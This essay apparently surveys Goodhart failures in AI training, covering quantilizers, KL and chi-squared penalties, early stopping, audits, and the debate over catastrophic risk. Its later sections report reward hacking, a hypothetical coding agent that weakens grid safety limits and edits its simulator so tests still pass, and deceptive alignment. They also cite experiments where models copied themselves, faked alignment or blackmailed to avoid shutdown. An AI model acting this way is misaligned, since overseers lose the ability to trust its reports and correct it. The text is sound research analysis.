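If a program can check the goal exactly, a hand-written proxy will probably last longer than a learned one. The mathematics results support this, although rules reject more good answers as the model improves. Having a judge recheck the rejected answers can recover some of the good ones, but it brings back the risk of reward hacking.

If nobody can write down the goal, the choice is between a learned proxy and a hand-written rule that omits part of it. A formula based on a well-tested law can still be safer for the part of the problem that the law covers. Average traffic speed is not based on such a law, and Pan and colleagues' results give little reason to trust rules like this when a capable agent is optimizing against them.

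Much of the difference between rules and judges may come from how many inputs the optimizer controls. An answer matcher checks only the final answer, so nothing else the model writes can change the result. When a judge reads the whole solution, any part of it can affect the score. Hand-written tests lose this advantage when an agent can edit the test files, or when code can pass in many ways without working.

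Updating helps both kinds of proxy. A new rule can close a known loophole at once, as with the code for graphics processors, but it does nothing about loopholes nobody has noticed. New ratings can correct mistakes that no one could have described in advance, but each round costs money and may change the reward model's other scores. Wang and colleagues argue that every such proxy simplifies what people want, so the source of the reward isn't the core problem. This helps explain why both kinds fail, but it doesn't show that they fail equally soon.

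The comparisons by Cai et al., Huang et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. are the most useful because each holds the task fixed. Differences between tasks could explain both DeepSeek's experience and the contrast between Gao's smooth curves and Pan's sudden drops. Even the best comparisons are biased in favour of hand-written proxies, because researchers can measure a failure precisely only when they can compute the goal or look up the answer, and those are the goals people can write good rules for.

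## Ways to limit the damage

Both learned and hand-written proxies can fail under strong optimization, and an engineer rarely knows in advance how much optimization will cause failure. One response is to change the proxy, as conservative objective models do when they lower the predictions for strange designs. The remedies below keep the proxy and either restrain the optimizer or check what it has found. For extremal failure, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it comes from a drastically different region. This advice is difficult to follow because it requires finding out where that region begins.

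### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It starts from a base process that produces ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take, each with some probability. A q-quantilizer ranks these options by proxy value and draws one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.01, it draws from the top 1%.

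The options in the top fraction have a total base probability of q. The quantilizer therefore chooses each of them with probability p(a)/q and never chooses any other option, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the harm that option a does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

expected harm ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base process

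If the base process causes some disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. This worst case occurs if all the disastrous options are in the top 1%. An optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring option might cause the disaster every time.

A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy value of any chooser that keeps expected harm within 1/q times the base level, whatever the harm turns out to be. Such a chooser must keep each option's probability at or below p(a)/q, where p(a) is the option's base probability, because all the harm might come from an option that exceeds this cap. The best plan under the cap is to give the highest-scoring options as much probability as it allows, which is what a quantilizer does. Taking the best of 100 draws obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If scores follow a normal distribution, it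 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

In Gans's example, the worst of three answers has the highest reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 achieves an average quality of 0.88, slightly better than any of the searches compared in the example. With q = 0.02, it always returns the worst answer. Someone who didn't know the answers' true quality couldn't tell which q to use.

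The bound is also useful only if the base process rarely causes disasters. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in 100, the bound for q = 0.01 is 100%, which rules out nothing. Even a small risk adds up over many choices. If the base process has a one-in-a-million risk per choice, it has about a 1% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 separate choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have 100 times that risk per choice, or one in 10,000, which would raise the overall chance to about 63%.

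Harm that depends on a combination of choices is worse, because the increases in likelihood from quantilizing each choice separately multiply. Suppose the base process picks two random numbers between 0 and 1, the score is their sum, and q is one eighth. Quantilizing each number separately gives an average total of 1.88, but it can make a particular pair 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair together limits that factor to 8 but lowers the average total to 1.67. A long series of choices is therefore safe only if the quantilizer ranks whole plans, which reduces how much it gains from each step.

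Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines what the designer has to assume. He splits the goal into the proxy and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only do harm, and costs k points on average in human demonstrations, then

average goal value of a q-quantilizer ≥ its average proxy value − k/q

Suppose demonstrations average 10 on the proxy and the top tenth average 15. If k is 0.2, the quantilizer guarantees a value of 13, while copying the demonstrations guarantees 9.8. If k is 1, the quantilizer guarantees 5 and copying guarantees 9.

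The result changes if the hidden part can also do good. For example, one ordinary action in 100 might do 1,000 points of hidden good and another might do 1,000 points of hidden harm. They cancel out in the base process, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only the harmful one. Carey proves that when hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training each one to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the proxy leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks, but only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse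 than imitation. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but the ones he tested had to learn the behaviour from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

### Penalties for moving away from a base model

The KL penalty used in chatbot training limits only the average shift in behaviour, so the model can produce a rare output much more often with little increase in the penalty.

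Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how much this matters when the reward has heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an output by more than t is 1/t². Outputs overrated by more than 1,000 then have a base probability of one in a million. A chatbot that produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before raises its average reward by at least 10, at a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Producing outputs overrated by more than a million just once in 100,000 answers would give the same increase at a divergence of 0.00015 nats. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the answers get no better.

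Normal errors don't allow this. If they have a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 is so rare that producing it 1% of the time requires a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty enough makes the goal value arbitrarily high if the goal has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed. A direct search for high-scoring texts found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that text 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02. This is some evidence against heavy tails in those models. But the guarantee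 also requires independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked. A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward.

The penalty has a different weakness when the base model imitates people the developer trusts. Suppose those people never take some action, but the imitation takes it one time in 1,000 because it hasn't learned to rule it out. A chatbot identical to the imitation would take the action just as often and receive no penalty.

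*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gets worse in new situations. It considers an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and favours simple ones. For each hypothesis, a slightly longer one predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. No data from before the event can separate the two. If the addition takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator gives the longer hypothesis at least about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. An agent can then behave normally until the event and maximize its reward from then on, with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats over its whole life.

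More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem is about an ideal predictor that nobody can build, so they also trained a language model, Mixtral, with a KL penalty. The base model tends to leave some probability on simple behaviour, and the trained model exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

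Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative: an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything the person might do. In theory, this restores the protection. Someone must be available to answer, however, and the exact method requires too much computation to run, so they couldn't test it.

### Penalizing changes in the states visited

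*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as the loss of a correlation between a proxy and the goal. A measure counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the goal over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less of the goal than the base policy did. This definition excludes measures that were never any good. It also excludes cases in which too much optimization lowers performance on the goal from its peak but leaves it above the base policy's level, which many people would still call a Goodhart failure.

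The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure the proxy and the goal in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the goal plus an error that is uncorrelated with the goal and has variance 1 − r². The average error that a new policy can meet depends on how far its visits differ from the base policy's, which Laidlaw and colleagues measure with the chi-squared divergence:

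χ² = the average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1, over the new policy's visits

The average error is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so

gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8, a policy that gains 0.8 on the proxy with χ² = 1 will gain at least 0.25 on the goal. A policy that gains 1.0 on the proxy with χ² = 4 might lose 0.25 on the goal. The optimizer should therefore maximize the proxy gain minus the square-root term, which gives it more freedom when the correlation is higher.

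Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare events that become common. In the heavy-tailed example, producing a one-in-a-million output 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. For the even rarer outputs, the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats, while the χ² divergence stays at about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in both the situations an agent reaches and the actions it takes in each one. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a program that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that, with few exceptions, penalties on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement in the goal.

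They tested the penalties in five settings: Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations, a chatbot, and the tomato-watering grid world. In the insulin simulation, health was the goal and low cost was the proxy. The table gives the median goal score over five runs; higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
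| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the goal itself | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

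Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy was disastrous in every case. In the traffic and insulin simulations, the χ² penalty on situations and actions produced more than 80% of the improvement that training on the goal itself did. In the epidemic simulation, it produced only 11%. The two ways of applying the penalty are the same for the chatbot because it answers only once. Its results with χ² were better than with KL, but the difference was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

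These scores are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify because they had the goal score. A developer without it would have to guess the strength or use the formula, which requires an estimate of r. The researchers did find that the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. Applying the penalty to situations also requires a second network to estimate their frequencies throughout training, because nobody can calculate them exactly in a large environment.

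### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward can fall when a search reaches a limit and turns to follow it. They propose stopping the search before such a fall could begin. Their rule assumes the designer knows an upper bound θ on the angle between the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and the direction in which the true reward rises fastest.

Suppose the search is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's own direction. The true reward's direction could be another θ degrees away. If φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, the next step raises every true reward that the assumption allows. Otherwise some of them might fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the rule is to stop when

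proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

With θ = 30 degrees, training stops once a step gains less than 50% of what it would gain without constraints. With θ = 60 degrees, the threshold is 87%. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks steadily, as it does when the search always takes the steepest path, stopping at this point gives the best worst-case result along the path.

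In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any allowed true reward might fall, even if most would keep rising. In about four fifths of their cases, the true reward would never have fallen, so stopping early could only lose reward. The loss was smaller when the proxy was closer to the true reward.

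A designer who sets θ too low loses the guarantee and may do as badly as with no rule. Someone who can occasionally measure the goal, for example by asking experts, can estimate the angle, or can stop when the measured goal value starts to fall. Stopping this way gives up less, but it requires enough good measurements to detect the fall.

### Auditing the winners

All these methods rely on an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be, and the usual evidence for it is the proxy's accuracy. Ma and Zhao prove that accuracy can be almost useless for this purpose. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and a model scores all of them correctly except one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. The model's R-squared is 0.9995, but it picks the worthless candidate. Conversely, a model that predicts 0 and 3 for two candidates worth 0 and 1 has an R-squared of −7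 but picks the better one.

Searching a pool of N candidates can make a rare overestimate up to N times as likely to be picked, so an engineer who tests random candidates has to check a large number of them. To be 95% confident that picks from pools of 100 go wrong at most 1% of the time, the engineer would need about 30,000 random checks with no serious overestimates.

Ma and Zhao's audit instead copies the way the engineer will use the model:

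1. Draw a pool of candidates of the size the real search will use.
2. Let the model pick its winner.
3. Measure the winner's true value, and measure one new random candidate for comparison.
4. Repeat, and count how often the winner falls short of its prediction or loses clearly to the random candidate.

About 300 rounds without a serious overestimate give the same 95% confidence as the 30,000 random checks.

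They tested the audit on 432 fitted models, spanning six model types, three amounts of training data and three tasks. In two tasks the candidates were settings for a learning program, and in the third they were 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. Every candidate had been trained in advance, so the true values were known. Half the models were fitted only to candidates from the worse half. With 120 rounds per model, the audit tracked regret better than R-squared did in every comparison. With thousands of rounds, its rank correlation with regret rose to between 0.89 and 0.99, but an audit that long comes close to measuring the outcome directly. The rank correlation for R-squared was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two simpler tasks and was weakest on the network designs.

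A model's overall accuracy isn't enough to predict how well it will select candidates. Two models built the same way seriously overrated similar shares of random candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. But when each picked from pools of 1,000, one never chose an overrated candidate and the other always did.

The audit requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it covers only one fitted model, one source of candidates and one pool size. Retraining the model or changing the search requires a new audit. An audit of picks from random pools is also weak evidence about a gradient search, which can reach designs that no pool would contain.

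Whether an audit is worthwhile depends on how often the engineer will use the model. For the network designs, finding one in the top 1% took 1/25 as many measurements with an audited model as with random search. Including the training data and the audit itself, the model took 1/14 as many measurements as random search for a project that needed 100 such designs, and 1/6 as many for one that needed 25. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can't reduce the number of measurements needed to be sure of the best candidate when the engineer makes a single choice from a fixed list of unrelated candidates.

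### Measuring again

New measurements can also correct the proxy in the region the search has reached. GNoME's predictions of stable crystals became far more reliable over six rounds of such corrections. Ma and Zhao recommend using the model to help choose what to measure, but using only measurements to decide what to report. Treating predictions as data can make the model's mistakes appear to be confirmed.

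In one test, a search guided by a good model reached its target after 94 measurements, compared with 204 for random choice. A model trained only on poor candidates did worse than random choice for most of the search. This wasted measurements but didn't lead to a false report, because the search always recommended the best candidate it had measured. When the same poor model chose a candidate without any checking, the predicted score was 0.43 but the actual score was 0.34.

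The best place to take new measurements depends on what is wrong with the model. In simulated problems, Ma and Zhao corrupted an otherwise perfect model by making it overrate some candidates. When they corrected the highest predictions first, the model became trustworthy again after 50 to 530 corrections, while 6,400 random corrections were never enough. But when they trained a model from scratch, measuring only its top predictions took 1,800 measurements to reach the same standard that evenly spread measurements reached with 600. Some of the searches that measured only top predictions settled on a merely decent region and never tested the alternatives.

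Karwowski and colleagues suggest a similar way to collect new information about the reward during training, using their stopping rule to decide when it is needed. When the next step might lower some plausible true reward, the designer finds out more about the reward, and then training continues. The researchers leave most of this idea to future work. It would keep much of the reward that a permanent stop gives up, but would require more human judgements.

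Measuring the goal again is too slow when results take years to appear, as with fractures in an osteoporosis trial. An optimizer that makes thousands of choices a day would have moved to other options long before the results arrived. Measuring again is dangerous when people must be harmed to produce the evidence, as in the torcetrapib trial, where the evidence against the drug was the deaths of patients taking it. Researchers can limit such losses by moving in small steps and stopping a trial early, as they did over decades with LDL cholesterol, but each step takes time.

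Very rare disasters are the hardest to rule out by testing. Establishing with 95% confidence that a policy causes a disaster less than one time in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without one. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, that many trials would be expected to produce three disasters. A quantilizer avoids the need to test the new policy this way, but it relies on the record of the base process instead. Showing that a base process causes a disaster less than one time in a million takes about three million trials without one. Such a record may exist for ordinary human behaviour, but not for a newly trained imitation of it.

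## The argument for catastrophic AI risk and its critics

Some AI safety researchers think extremal Goodhart could cause a disaster from which people would never recover. Their versions differ in detail but share five premises:

1. Developers train an AI system towards a proxy for what people want.
2. The proxy fits the goal well in ordinary situations.
3. A more capable system reaches situations far from the ordinary ones.
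4. In those situations, the outcome that scores best on the proxy is bad by the goal.
5. People can't correct the harm in time.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend the first premise by arguing that people's wishes are too vague to settle many cases, while a training program needs an explicit mathematical objective. They add that a model trained on finite data with limited computing power won't satisfy even a perfect objective exactly. Few critics dispute either point.

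*Context disaster*, an article on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the next two premises with an AI system that tries to produce smiles. While the system is weak, its best method is to make people happy, and every test goes well. Later it learns to build things molecule by molecule, and its best method becomes filling space with tiny smiley faces. Let U be the system's score and V the value of the result to people, with V = 0 if nobody runs the system. Let π(t) be the policy with the highest expected U among those the system can find at time t. The failure occurs when, for some later time u,

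E[V | π(t)] > 0 but E[V | π(u)] < 0

The system's decision rule and its score are the same at both times. Only its options have changed.

The smile example comes from an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training AI to make people smile. In *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky uses it to defend the fourth premise. The smiley faces are tiny because making them smaller allows more of them. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extremes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of this for cases where resources are limited.

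Yudkowsky expects simple repairs to fail. Suppose an owner tells a machine to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, and the machine floods the workshop because more water scores higher. If the owner forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If the owner gives full marks for four buckets and no more for additional water, the machine may still build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. These are thought experiments, and they assume a system that takes any gain in score, however small.

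Yudkowsky lists two further assumptions. One is that human values are too complex to write down in full. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that a highly intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, so intelligence alone doesn't make it pursue what people intended.

*The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, supports the fifth premise by pointing to speed. AI systems already write much faster than people, and developers can redesign them quickly, so a self-improving system could advance faster than people can respond. Maier and colleagues add that almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and keeps its options open. Strong optimization would therefore favour resisting correction, whatever the proxy was. Investigators limited the deaths in the torcetrapib trial by stopping it, but according to the fifth premise, people would have no similar option with such an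 AI system.

### Moral views that agree only on everyday cases

The fourth premise assumes that the goal is still well defined in extreme situations. In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that it may not be. He started from surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries come first when people report how much positive emotion they feel. A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those cases don't determine which measure the word refers to, so two people can use it the same way for years and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

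Alexander thinks moral theories have the same problem. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules agree that giving to charity is good and robbing the poor is bad. But with unlimited power to arrange the world, a utilitarian might fill it with drugged rats in permanent bliss, and a believer might fill it with people singing hymns forever. He compares this to train lines that share a track through several stations and then separate.

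This is more extreme than the usual case of tails coming apart, in which the person with the strongest grip still usually has strong arms. The best future under one moral view can be an abomination under another. Alexander adds that most people hold several of these views at once, so the conflict would arise even within one person.

If he is right, an AI system can't learn which extreme future to aim for from more data on everyday judgements, because people agree on the everyday cases. He says the problem arises only for those who think morality depends on human ideas of it. Someone who thinks moral facts exist independently can reply that one of the views is right even in extreme cases, though a developer would still have to find out which. The argument also doesn't show that every unfamiliar future is bad, since some might be good under all the views. It does give a reason to stay within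 the range where the views agree, as quantilizers are meant to do.

### A theorem about proxies and catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize part of the argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.

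They define catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world in ways that have nothing to do with what people want. A policy is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold between these two baselines. The definition is broad, because the threshold can be as high as the useless robot's level.

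The simplest case has only safe and unsafe outcomes. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, a the chance that the agent can reach any given outcome, and v the required probability of a safe result, where v is greater than s. The proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the goal:

(1/a) × [v × log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

To see why, suppose the outcomes are sorted at random into 1/a groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in many of the groups, which requires separate information for each.

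If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent must succeed half the time, each group requires about 4 bits. If the chance of reaching a given outcome is one in a billion, the total is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers train language models on far more text than that, although only some of it concerns what people want.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a much larger figure. They treat an outcome as everything a coding agent will observe in the future, and say that specifying one might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula gives the number of bits needed to identify some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one completely. Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured.

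The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other, which would make it impossible to learn a goal from examples. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, while different groups remain unrelated. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance could be just as small, but their calculation assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. If one group were as broad as "the power grid keeps running", a capable agent could nearly always reach it, and the bound might fall to a few bits. The theorem would then no longer show that a simple proxy is dangerous, though a low bound wouldn't prove that it is safe.

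Their example of a failure is more persuasive than their estimate of its likelihood. In the example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The reported number of power cuts falls while the risk of a huge blackout rises. An agent that wrote random code would never cause this failure, because the company would reject its changes.

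A third theorem concerns limited capability. If a proxy can contain any information at all, however little, then some proxy within that limit, optimized to a suitable strength, does better than the uninformed baseline. The theorem assumes that some of the policies that look equally good at the start are in fact better than others. The optimization includes a KL penalty for moving away from those starting policies, much as in chatbot training. Marklund and colleagues call the result "Goldilocks' Law". It shows that a useful level of optimization exists, but not how to find it or how large the gain would be.

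Maier and colleagues argue that because nobody can write down the goal, nobody can calculate in advance where more optimization will start to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. This case for caution is sound. Their argument that active harm is a "plausible default", because errors can grow in the many directions the proxy leaves unconstrained, is weaker. The harm depends on how heavy the tail of the proxy's error is compared with the goal's, and if nobody can measure those tails, nobody knows whether the error's tail is heavy enough to cause harm.

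### Small errors and learned concepts

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes the fourth premise. People's values differ even after long reflection, so human values cover a region rather than a point. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within that region would be no worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. The risk then depends on how close training can bring an AI system's values to that region, and Grace thinks it may bring them very close.

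Grace's main evidence is how well models learn complicated concepts. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile because leaving out a single component, such as boredom, could lead to endless repetition of one perfect moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks wrong, yet image generators rarely leave out the nose. A child drawing a face or a philosopher listing human values from memory might make that kind of mistake. A model trained on many examples makes smaller errors, and Grace can't think of a slight error in learned values that would be disastrous.

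She is right if "small" means small everywhere. Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than ε for any possible outcome. The highest-scoring outcome is worth at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least as high as the score of the truly best outcome, which is at least the best outcome's value minus ε. The highest-scoring outcome is therefore worth at most 2ε less than the best one, however hard the system optimizes.

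The errors that worry Grace's opponents are small on average but very large in a few situations. For example, a learned reward might score ordinary situations almost perfectly but give the highest score when someone has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine. Fluri and colleagues' theorems allow this combination of low average error and large regret. More examples of ordinary situations wouldn't remove the error, because the raters would see the same reassuring pictures and make the same mistake.

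The comparison with faces has a similar weakness, because an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer looks for whatever a scoring model rates highest. When researchers searched for images that classifiers would label with the most confidence, they found patterns and nearly blank pictures. An AI system asked to do something no person has done can't produce a typical example, because no examples exist.

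Both sides can therefore be right about different systems. Grace's evidence applies to a system that imitates good behaviour, while her opponents' evidence applies to one that searches for the highest score, so it is important to know which kind developers are building.

### Whether trained systems search for the highest score

The step from the third premise to the fourth relies on the unstated assumption that a system able to reach the proxy's best outcome will try to. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects this assumption. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading, which requires a scoring rule that gives the right answer for every conceivable plan, "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

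Turner contrasts two agents. The first cares only about how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect its plan to produce, so it has a reason to look for plans that fool that person. The second wants diamonds, and a plan that merely looks as if it would produce them is no use to it. Similarly, a person who values friendship doesn't search for whatever would most strongly trigger their sense of having met a friend. Rewards during training strengthen some decision-making habits and weaken others, and Turner thinks they can produce the second kind of agent even if the reward would be easy to fool.

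Such values don't have to work in every situation either. In one of Turner's examples, a man is kind except when he stays at a particular holiday home, where he becomes violent. If he knows this and wants to be kind, he can stay away from the house. An agent with mostly good values could likewise avoid situations where it would act badly, whereas a maximizer would seek out those situations if they scored well.

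Grace makes a related point that companies have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems if maximizers tend to cause expensive accidents. For example, a machine could tidy a house by following a vast number of rules of the form "if this, do that", without ever looking for strange new ways to make the house tidy.

Other alignment researchers reply that Turner has replaced one problem with another. If training can produce an imperfect scoring rule, it can also produce an agent with the wrong values, which might compete with people for resources instead of fooling a grader. They want the two risks compared. As for Grace's tidying machine, a task nobody has managed before requires a new method, so a system that reliably succeeds at such tasks must be able to find methods its designers didn't foresee.

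Developers also search for high scores themselves, both when they sample many answers and keep the top one and when they continue training against a reward model. Sampling this way doesn't depend on the model's goals. Turner's objection is strongest for a finished model acting on its own. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their theory. They note that a deployed model with fixed parameters isn't explicitly maximizing a reward, and that nobody has yet established when it will behave as if it were.

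### Knowing what people mean

The early examples assumed a system with a crude formula for its goal, such as the number of smiles. Language models, however, can explain that someone who asks for a full cauldron doesn't want a flood. If a model understands what people mean, developers might train it to act on that understanding, which would narrow the gap in the first premise. Marklund and colleagues cite the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and a 2024 video about the "dumb superintelligence" myth as examples of scepticism.

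Yudkowsky replies with the orthogonality thesis, that a system can identify what people meant without having the goal of doing it. The thesis concerns which systems are possible, but doesn't show which ones training will produce. A more specific reply is that understanding people helps a model both do what they want and predict what the grader will reward. These usually coincide, but when they differ, training reinforces the second. Better understanding also helps the model predict which mistakes people will miss.

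The objection shows that the crudest examples are much less likely, since a model can fill in what a careless instruction leaves out. It is weaker against cases where the grader itself is wrong, and it doesn't answer Alexander's problem, where people have no settled meaning for a model to understand.

### Correcting the harm in time

One objection to the argument, which the philosopher John Danaher considers forceful, is that developers can test an AI system in a confined setting before releasing it. *Context disaster* answers that tests on a weak system provide no statistical guarantee about a strong one, just as draws from one barrel provide none about a different barrel. The tests may still be informative if the two systems are similar.

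The article also describes a harder case, in which the system knows that its aims differ from its developers' and behaves well until they can no longer change it. Yudkowsky compares this to a stranger who will handle a billion-dollar payment tomorrow. Asking him for five-dollar bills today wouldn't test his honesty, because a con man would hand them over too. Such deception would hide an extremal failure from the people who could fix it, though it isn't itself extremal Goodhart, since the proxy needn't fail at high values. Danaher objected that, on this view, no amount of good behaviour could be reassuring. Yudkowsky agrees that the short-term results of outward behaviour can't be, but he allows that monitoring a system's reasoning could provide better evidence.

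Grace doubts that a somewhat superhuman system could overpower people, because human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. People can also refuse to give AI systems money, legal rights or trust, and they will have AI tools of their own.

These points are good reasons to doubt a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system. They are less reassuring about large numbers of systems, which could cooperate and copy themselves, or about more capable later systems. The outcome then depends on whether people's ability to supervise AI, including with help from other AI, improves as fast as the systems do. People could also lose control gradually, still owning everything on paper but finding it harder to get what they want.

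### Recent evidence

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they learn to game the grading. This assumes that models learn to seek the score, which Turner disputes. Christiano knows the training methods well, but his warning is a forecast.

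Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes failures of the kind that concern him. Models oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. This happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, as one would expect from the second and third premises. These failures also show that understanding a request isn't enough to make a model carry it out honestly. But a careful user can often catch these everyday faults, and the author acknowledges that many people, especially at AI companies, think current systems are genuinely trying to do what they should.

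Maier and colleagues cite more alarming behaviour in controlled experiments, where models tried to copy themselves elsewhere, pretended to share their trainers' aims, or used blackmail to avoid being shut down. Two reasoning models often exploited flaws in a chess program to register a win when they were losing. Such experiments bear on the fifth premise because they show that a model can find these strategies. But experimenters designed many of the situations to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

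Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless and that developers can usually fix each one. This is weaker evidence against catastrophic risk than it seems, because even if the argument for that risk is right, failures should be harmless and fixable while systems are weak. How failures change as systems become more capable should be more informative, but the evidence is mixed. Larger reward models held up better under optimization and larger image models were harder to fool, but larger networks in the traffic simulations found worse loopholes.
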